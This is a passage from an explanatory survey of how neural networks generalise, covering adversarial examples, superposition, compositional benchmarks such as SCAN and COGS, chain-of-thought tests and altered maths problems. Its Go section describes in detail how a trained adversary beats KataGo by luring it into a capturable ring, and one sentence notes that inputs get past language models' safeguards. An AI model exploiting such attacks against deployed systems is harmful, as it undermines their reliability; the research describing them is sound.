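minimise, over the weights, the average of (the maximum loss over all allowed changes to the input)

During training, the computer attacks each image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked image. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network this way using their one-step attack, which reduced its error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more, because random noise rarely changes an image in a harmful direction.

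Attacks with several steps are stronger than single-step ones, and many defences that looked good at first turned out to be weak. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore tests defences with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The resulting "robust accuracy" is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under these attacks, so a better attack could lower it.

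In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared RobustBench's models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 75.28% when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels. It scored 93.6% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The table gives averages over all the defended models of each kind, published between 2018 and 2024. The last column compares them with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

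| Images and largest allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The losses for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are approximate, because many of the defended models had no exact counterpart. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points. Ilyas and colleagues' theory would predict some loss, since adversarial training stops a network from using features that help on normal images.

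More computing power makes networks more robust, but slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial images. Attacking each image in ten steps meant that a training step took nine times as much computation as usual. Their best network reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the best score in Bunzel's comparison two years later was only about a point higher. They predicted from the trend across their networks that robust accuracy would level off near 90%.

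They estimated that people would also score about 90% on the attacked images. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a perfect score would not be desirable. Matching people would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. This estimate extrapolates to about a billion times the computation of their largest training run and assumes that methods do not improve, so it mainly shows that scaling up the methods of 2024 was impractical.

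### Superposition as a possible cause

Recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the directions are not all at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. The cost is interference, because activating one feature then slightly activates others:

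reading for a feature = its own activation + sum of (activation of each other feature × its overlap with this one)

On normal inputs, most features are inactive, so their overlaps with a target feature add little to its reading. An attacker can activate many features at once. If 50 unrelated features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, activating each by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to its reading. The linear explanation applies the same arithmetic to pixels.

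Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. If large networks work the same way, making them robust would mean storing fewer features, which could explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

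Their evidence from real image classifiers is less direct, because nobody can measure superposition in them exactly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. It reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained classifiers more accurately than those of ordinary ones, as one would expect if adversarially trained classifiers had less superposition. In the last stage of an ordinary classifier, attacked images activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for normal images.

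Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, could predict the attacks in small networks almost exactly from how the features were arranged. When each class had enough room for its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. They also tested whether attacks transferred between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 5% transferred when the training data left the arrangement open, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

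They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. With only two units in that layer, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, one for each class, the correlation fell to 0.16, but some attacks still succeeded. Superposition among the classes is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples but not necessary for them, as Stevinson and colleagues conclude. Interference in earlier layers might explain the remaining attacks, but the team tested mainly the last layer.

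Superposition and non-robust features can both explain transfer, so transfer alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each network stores it.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go is a good test of whether such weaknesses disappear as a system becomes more capable, because programs have played it better than any human for years. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program when the attacks began, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It learned mainly by playing against itself.

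In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played legal moves against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. Training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on a powerful home computer. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

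A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The expert won even after giving the bot nine stones, a head start that would make a human professional virtually certain to win.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from such ring positions. The original attacker then won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of games against the defended version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, to test whether the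 convolutional architecture caused the weakness.

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

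The rows for the same program involve different attackers. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions. Every attacker in the table used some version of the ring except the one in the top row, which led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit.

The defences made attacks harder. Programs needed little compute to learn to beat any fixed attacker, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. But what the programs learned did not carry over to rings of slightly different shapes, which amateurs handle easily. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only against copies of itself.

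KataGo was strong against normal opponents, but this was little evidence of how it would perform in the worst case. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring before they did. After they published it, other people used it to beat several leading programs. A failure that is very rare in normal use can therefore become common when opponents look for it.

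These experiments cover one game and programs trained in similar ways, so they don't show that every highly capable system has such a weakness. Go programs should be among the easier systems to defend, though, because an attacker can make only legal moves. Language models accept almost any text, and attackers have also found inputs that get past their safeguards.

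## Networks trained from scratch on known rules

Training a network from scratch on an artificial task gives experimenters the most control. They choose the rule and generate every training example, so they know exactly how each test question differs from the training data. However, most of these networks are small, and their tasks may have a vocabulary of a dozen words. A network that starts from random weights also lacks the years of language use that a person taking the same test has had.

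### The challenge from Fodor and Pylyshyn

Much of this research responds to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if thoughts consist of symbols that keep their meaning when rearranged, like the letters in a formula. Neural networks are not guaranteed to be systematic, because a designer could just as well build one that handles the first sentence but not the second.

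Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be systematic if it implemented a system of symbols. But they argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware that implements them.

In 1998, Gary Marcus trained networks to copy binary numbers, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit. The training numbers were all even, so they ended in 0. A person who sees 0010 copied as 0010 and 1010 copied as 1010 will usually copy 1111 as 1111, but the networks typically output 1110.

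Gradient descent explains this failure. For a single example, the gradient for each weight is the sending unit's activation times the receiving unit's error signal. The last input unit is always 0 in training, so its outgoing weights keep their random starting values. The target for the last output unit is also always 0, so training pushes that unit towards 0 whatever the input. Learning to copy the other digits doesn't help, because each output unit has its own weights. A network that used the same weights for every digit would copy odd numbers correctly.

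Both "copy the number" and "copy the number but end with 0" fit the training data. Marcus showed that this kind of network does not share people's preference for the first rule.

### SCAN

The best-known modern version of the challenge is SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. The network must translate each command into a sequence of actions, so "jump left" becomes a left turn and then a jump, and "jump thrice" becomes three jumps. There are only 13 words and six actions. Lake and Baroni tested 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and were then the standard choice for translation. The table gives the best average accuracy for each way of dividing the commands into training and test sets.

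| Commands left out of training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left", which training included only on its own | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump", which training included only on its own | 1.2% |

The random division was easy even with little training data. One network reached about 93% accuracy after training on only 4% of the commands, but that 4% contained nearly every part of the test commands many times in other combinations.

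The tests in the two bottom rows differ, though they look alike, because turning left also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", while jumping occurs only in the answer to "jump". The networks had therefore practised using turning left, but not jumping, in longer sequences. Their activations for "jump" were also unlike those for "run", "walk" and "look", so what they had learned about "run twice" did not transfer.

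When a network was also trained on a few combined commands with "jump", its accuracy on the rest rose only gradually, from 38.3% with eight different examples to 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had discovered the rule for "twice" would need no such examples. Networks still made odd mistakes with "turn left", despite the high score. One, for example, got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong.

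*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, a 2019 review, describes this as fuzzy generalisation by similarity, as Fodor and Marcus had predicted. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) showed that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation, so the test can overstate a network's ability to generalise as well as understate it.

### COGS

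*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) used sentences closer to ordinary English and trained networks to translate them into logical formulas that state who did what to whom. The networks got 96 to 99% of ordinary held-out sentences right but only 16 to 35% of those in a separate generalisation set.

That set contains 21 kinds of new sentence, which *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) divides into two main classes. Lexical generalisation requires handling a familiar word in a familiar structure where that word has not appeared before. For example, "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. Structural generalisation requires handling a new arrangement of phrases. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" are always objects, and in the test they are subjects. Structural generalisation was much harder, and for years almost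 no model made progress on it.

Some of this difficulty came from the notation. A network can work out the meaning of a sentence and still be marked wrong for writing the formula in the wrong format. *ReCOGS* (2023) identified three incidental details of the formulas that strongly affected scores. When the formulas were rewritten in an equivalent form, even simple models could handle some cases that had looked impossible. The original scores therefore understate what the networks had learned about meaning.

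### Practising on many small languages

Lake and Baroni later produced one of the strongest replies to the challenge they had revived. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks instead of one large one. Each task used a miniature language with its own word meanings. The network received a few instructions with their answers, then had to carry out new instructions in the same language. Because a word such as "dax" could mean something different in every task, the network could do well across tasks only by working out the meanings from the examples and recombining them.

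People who took a similar test with invented words gave the systematic answer about 80% of the time, and so did the network. It also made some of the same mistakes, such as matching every new word to exactly one symbol. This kind of training raised accuracy on SCAN's combinations with "jump" to more than 99%.

The network still got all of SCAN's longer sequences wrong, as well as every sentence in the three structural classes of COGS. It had practised using words in new combinations but not producing longer answers or new sentence structures. The experiment refutes the claim that an ordinary network cannot be systematic, but the network learned this skill from its training tasks and could apply it only to the kind of novelty they contained. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar success with networks trained on many tasks, which handled combinations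 of colours and animals missing from their examples. Like people, they did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

### Does scale produce compositional generalisation?

Special training tasks may be unnecessary if ordinary training data are varied enough. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) tested this in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. Each task combined a few modules from a larger set. A module was a table of weights, and the sum of a task's modules defined a small network whose outputs the trained network had to reproduce. The number of possible tasks grows quickly with the number of modules in each. There are 560 ways to choose 3 modules from 16, and 8,008 ways to choose 6.

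With enough training tasks, standard networks handled the left-out combinations almost perfectly, and the number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better, although they had more capacity to memorise. In the experiments with 16 modules, the networks' predictions accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs for new combinations. This held for six ways of describing the task, including one in which the network had to infer the modules from examples.

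Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can implement the rule with a size that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas the number of units needed to memorise every combination grows exponentially. The proof does not show that training will find such a network, but the experiments suggest that it often does.

Training must also include every module, and each group of modules must sometimes appear with modules outside it. SCAN's "jump" fails a similar requirement, since training never combines it with the words that modify other actions. The tasks were themselves small ReLU networks, which favoured the networks being trained, but the results also held on a second set of tasks about moving around a grid.

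The amount of training data and its variety need separate tests because they can affect generalisation differently. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) controlled which combinations of visual properties image classifiers saw in training. In the basic settings, accuracy was 27 to 95% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. Adding more images of the same combinations was not enough to fix this, but adding more values of each property helped. This agrees with the earlier finding that language models trained with a large vocabulary followed a rule that small-vocabulary models did not.

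### Longer problems

SCAN's long commands require a network to carry out more steps and to keep going past the point where every training answer ended. Lake and Baroni separated these two difficulties by preventing the networks from stopping before the correct length. The best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so much of the failure came from stopping at the wrong point. Even then, accuracy fell from about 96% for sequences of 24 actions to 23% for sequences of 48.

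Transformers also have a problem with positions. They process all the symbols of an input in parallel, so they need a position encoding, a set of numbers that indicates where each symbol is. Suppose a transformer learns to add numbers of up to five digits, written like "123+456". Matching digits, such as the 1 and the 4, are four places apart in this sum and six places apart in the longest training sums. In a sum of two 20-digit numbers they are 21 places apart, a distance the network never had to use in training.

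Designers can solve this by giving matching digits the same position number, so that the units digits of both numbers share one position number and the tens digits share the next. Cho and colleagues did this in *Position Coupling* (2024), and their transformers, trained on sums of up to 30 digits, could add numbers of up to 200 digits. As with the shortest-path networks described earlier, the designers had supplied part of the solution. Zhou and colleagues, whose work is summarised in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026), argue that a transformer will generalise to longer problems only if it can represent a rule that works at every length more simply than a shortcut tied to particular positions.

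Writing out the steps also helps, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and so can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces each symbol. Adding 1 to 99,999 requires passing a carry through every digit, and a longer string of 9s requires more steps. If the network writes down each digit and carry as it goes, each step is equally small however long the sum is. Anil and colleagues found in 2022 that fine-tuning alone did not make language models generalise to longer problems, but that large models generalised much better when the prompt included worked examples.

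In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) distinguish the length of an input from the number of reasoning steps it requires. A short logic puzzle may need more steps than a long row of repeated letters. They argue that training data alone can never prepare a network for every number of steps, because someone can always pose a problem with a longer solution than any in the training set.

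### Is chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage?

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* whether models learn to reason in steps or only to imitate the chains they were trained on.

The problems use strings of four letters and two main operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE would become NCCYR. The other moves every letter one position along the string, and the letter at the end wraps round to the other side. A typical problem applies two operations in turn, and the network writes the intermediate string before the final one.

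The networks were perfect on problems like those in training but failed after small changes:

- **Tasks.** A network trained only on the letter replacement followed by the move had to apply the replacement twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC as the first step, then moved the letters instead of replacing them again.
- **Length.** Networks trained on strings of four letters got no strings of three or five letters completely right. They tended to add or drop letters to get back to the familiar length.
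- **Format.** Inserting, deleting or changing symbols in the question reduced accuracy, and inserting a meaningless symbol did the most damage.

The networks could also get the intermediate step right and the answer wrong, or the reverse. In one test of a new combination, they wrote the correct intermediate string every time but gave the correct answer only 9.19% of the time. In another, the two operations gave the same result in either order, so networks trained on one order got the right answer for the other but wrote the wrong intermediate step.

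Zhao and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage". Goedecke objected in a blog post that their models were far too small to support this conclusion. The default network had about 68,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. In the current version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues partly answer this objection. They trained networks with up to 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned two existing language models on the letter problems, with similar results.

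| Test after fine-tuning on two-step problems | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% noise in the question | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| 30% noise in the question | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Size therefore doesn't fully explain the failures, but the narrowness of the training data could. If every training problem has exactly two steps, "always write two steps" fits the data as well as "follow the instructions". The same ambiguity arose in Marcus's example of even numbers. The networks had only a handful of operations and combinations to learn from, whereas Redhardt and colleagues found that generalisation appears when the training tasks are numerous and well connected. Training on a very small share of examples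 of a new combination also fixed the failures quickly. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as only slightly widening the range of familiar problems. Their data support that interpretation, but they did not test whether training on hundreds of varied operations would produce a general skill.

Goedecke's other objections are about the word "reasoning". The letter problems require following a fixed procedure, so the model never has to choose between approaches or notice a mistake and try something else, as language models often do in longer chains. Goedecke also points out that the study does not compare the models with people, who reason badly outside their own fields too. The experiment is good evidence that a model can write fluent steps without having learned a general procedure, but weak evidence about models trained on a wide range of problems.

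### Writing programs unlike those in training

Voigt and colleagues used a richer task and measured how far each test problem was from the training data. Their networks received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write an arithmetic program that computed the outputs from the inputs. The programs used one variable and up to six operations, such as addition, sine and square root, so the researchers could list every possible program.

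Programs can be similar in how they are written or in the function they compute. For example, exp(x + x) and exp(x) × exp(x) are written differently but compute the same function. Voigt and colleagues therefore placed every program on two maps, one based on its structure and the other on the shape of its graph. On shifted data, networks trained on examples chosen for both kinds of variety were correct on the first attempt about 19% of the time, compared with about 10% for networks trained on examples chosen for only one kind.

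Voigt and colleagues tested extrapolation by training networks on the 80% of programs nearest the centre of a map and testing them on the outer 20%. Performance fell by more than 30% when the required programs had unfamiliar structures. More computing power helped, but each doubling added about the same improvement as the last. They think progress will require combining networks with a search through candidate programs. The networks had to write short formulas without running or correcting them, so the result is weak evidence about coding systems that test their own programs.

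### Grokking

Networks sometimes learn a general rule long after they have fitted their training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) trained a transformer on half of all the problems in division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but took almost a million to reach the same accuracy on the other half. Someone who stopped training after 1,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

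*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how one such network added numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 positions, after training on 30% of the possible sums. The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations.

A clock with 12 positions shows the method. Each position is worth 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270° and 8 becomes 240°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with the standard formulas:

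cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0 × (−0.5) − (−1) × (−0.866) = −0.866

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = (−1) × (−0.5) + 0 × (−0.866) = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 150°, which is position 5, the correct answer to 9 + 8 on this clock. The network then gives each possible answer c a score equal to the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The score is 1 for position 5 and 0.866 for positions 4 and 6.

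That lead is small, and with 113 positions it would be tiny. The network therefore uses several rotation speeds and adds up the scores. If another hand moves 150° per position, the correct answer still scores 1, but positions 4 and 6 score −0.866. The correct answer then totals 2, positions 4 and 6 total 0, and the best wrong answer totals 1.

Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's weights and activations. Removing the rotation speeds the network relied on made its answers worse, while removing others did not. They also found that the network changed more gradually than its accuracy did. It first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the rotation method while keeping the memorised answers, and finally discarded those answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only in this last phase. A penalty on large weights appears to drive the process, because the rotation method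 can fit the same data with smaller weights. Regularising the representations directly can speed it up.

The network did learn a rule, but the held-out sums used numbers that appeared in many training sums. A number that never appeared in training would have no learned angle, so the network could not add it. The test is therefore more like SCAN's random split than its "jump" test.

### Symbolic structure inside trained networks

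Networks that handle words and phrases may also develop an internal structure that fits the rules. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for such a structure. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one list of numbers for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. A tensor product representation avoids this by multiplying every number for a word by every number for its role.

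Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (2, 1), "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become:

- cats as subject + dogs as object = (1, 0, 2, 0) + (0, 2, 0, 1) = (1, 2, 2, 1)
- dogs as subject + cats as object = (2, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 2) = (2, 1, 1, 2)

McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind, followed by a linear transformation, to the activations of trained networks. When they replaced the real activations with those from the formula, the networks largely gave the same output. This held both for small networks that manipulated lists and for seven language models. The formula also worked for new pairings of word and role, such as "scientist" as a subject when it had appeared only in other roles in the sentences used for fitting. By editing the activations, the researchers could make a model respond to "the clever doctor helped the lawyer"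 as if the lawyer were the clever one.

Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports McCoy's comparison with a pointillist painting, which looks like separate dots up close and a picture from further away. On this view, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that systematic thought needs symbolic structure but wrong to think that ordinary training would not supply it. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), a group that includes McCoy, argue instead in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that modern networks can combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly, so these abilities no longer show that human minds rely on symbols.

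The researchers chose tasks with a clear symbolic structure, and their formula describes how a model arranges information more than how it reasons with that information. One of the seven models was GPT-2-XL, a weak model from 2019, so arranging information this way is evidently not enough to make a model good at reasoning.

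## Altered versions of familiar problems given to language models

A language model that adds 27 and 35 correctly may have calculated the answer or recalled it from one of the many web pages that contain the sum. Retraining a large model without those pages is impractical, so experimenters alter the problem. They keep the method of solution but change a condition so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, for instance by asking for the sum in base 9. If accuracy falls, the model was probably relying on something specific to the familiar version. This only follows if the altered problem is no harder in other respects, and most disputes about these experiments are about whether it is harder.

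### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers appear in the model's training data. A high score may then reflect memorisation. Developers find it hard to keep public tests out of web data because people copy and discuss them on many sites.

Human scores can help to detect contamination. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People did better on the 2025 questions, which suggests that those questions were easier, but language models did worse, perhaps because their training data included the 2024 questions. Without the human scores, the models' lower results would have looked like the effect of a harder exam. The evidence is still indirect, since an exam can be easier for people and harder for a model.

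### Arithmetic in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered the rules of 11 kinds of task. They call the results counterfactual tasks because each one changes an assumption people normally make. One example is addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carry happens at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 35, the solver adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three units, then writes 3 and carries 1. The next column gives 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. A solver who works in base 10 as usual will answer 62.

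A model might fail only because it has misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a simpler check for each task, such as asking which number comes after 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). The table gives results for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, when it was told to think step by step.

| Task | Usual version | Altered version | Check on the altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10: 98.2% | Base 9: 38.6% | 90.0% |
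| Predicting the output of a Python program | Lists numbered from 0: 73.5% | Lists numbered from 1: 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Mostly sensible premises: 98.8% | Premises that contradict common sense: 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting position: 87.8% | Knights and bishops swapped: 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | Normal rules: 100% | One rule changed: 61.0% | 96.0% |

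GPT-4 usually understood the new rule but often failed to apply it. On the altered chess task, it did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Difficulty alone does not explain GPT-4's results for arithmetic in different bases. It scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which programmers use, but only 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10 but rarer in text.

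GPT-4 did more than recite memorised answers. It got 38.6% of base-9 sums right, far more than a model that had only memorised base-10 sums would, and 16 worked examples in the prompt raised its score to 88.4%. Models that did well on the usual version of a task also tended to do well on the altered one. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

Wu and colleagues also admit that some altered tasks may be harder than the originals. One task asks for a particular note of a well-known melody in an unfamiliar key. A musician might first recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which is an extra step. Wu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that people would also do worse on the altered tasks when time is limited but would get them right if they had long enough. People also accept bad arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion,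 so a model's sensitivity to common sense does not by itself set it apart from them.

GPT-5, a newer model, showed almost no sensitivity to wording in a different test of logic. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure*, a 2026 paper, tested it on the same 256 syllogisms in several forms. GPT-5 judged 99.6% correctly when they were written in ordinary words and 100% when they were written in long random symbols, a difference of one question. However, its explanation was wrong in roughly 10% of its correct judgements on the symbol version.

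### Embers of autoregression

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict language models' failures from how the models are trained. Autoregression means predicting the next word of a text from the words before it. A system trained to do this should do better on tasks that are common in web text. It should also do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is.

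One task was to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common on the web as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person following the instructions would find both shifts about equally easy to decode.

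The wrong answer is fluent English, which is consistent with the second prediction. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed 97% of word lists correctly when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely.

A statistical system can make such mistakes by combining two kinds of evidence:

support for an answer = fit with the coded message × likelihood as ordinary text

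Suppose the coded letters favour the right word over a rival by 5 to 1, but the rival is 20 times as likely in that position in ordinary text. Combining the two favours the rival by 4 to 1. Combining them is a sensible way to read a smudged letter, but not to decode a cipher that has exactly one correct solution.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering). The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. The model was still more accurate when the correct answer was likely text, and its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

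Part of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task remained in o1-preview, but it was harder to see. When McCoy and colleagues made a sorting task harder by choosing words that all began with "i", o1-preview did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It also scored 100% on acronyms made from first letters and 99.9% on those made from second letters, but used far more tokens when working with second letters. Similar scores near 100% can therefore hide a difference in how much work the familiar and unfamiliar versions require.

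### School mathematics with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra conditions, and others with a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer.

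| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical altered set, which the researchers saw as a sign of contamination.

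The evidence from new names and numbers is weak. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this part with 20 of the models. A model that cannot solve one of the 50 versions of a question will probably fail on the others, so the versions are not independent questions. After allowing for this, they found a statistically significant change in only eight models. The altered questions also contained somewhat larger numbers, and adjusting for that removed the effect in four of the eight. For five of the eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats.

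Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under one alternative set of statistical assumptions, which they reject. A non-significant result would not prove that a model was unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a drop of a few points is hard to detect.

Irrelevant clauses had a much bigger effect, which chance and slightly larger numbers cannot explain. Długosz and colleagues did not retest this effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190. Two models, including the reasoning model o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing models eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question, without the irrelevant clause, generally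 did not help.

School problems rarely include useless information, so both a model and a pupil could learn to use every number in the question. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a pupil who understood the mathematics would vary less than the models did, but they compare the models with an imagined pupil. Measuring how often real pupils make the same mistakes, such as subtracting the smaller kiwis from the total, would show how much of the failure is specific to language models. Irrelevant information also reduced accuracy much less in the best models of 2024 than in the weaker ones.

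### The dispute over letter-string analogies

Results from human participants were central to a dispute about analogies between strings of letters. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", most people say that "i j k l" should change to "i j k m", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, matched or beat people on puzzles like this and several other kinds of analogy. They argued that a general ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

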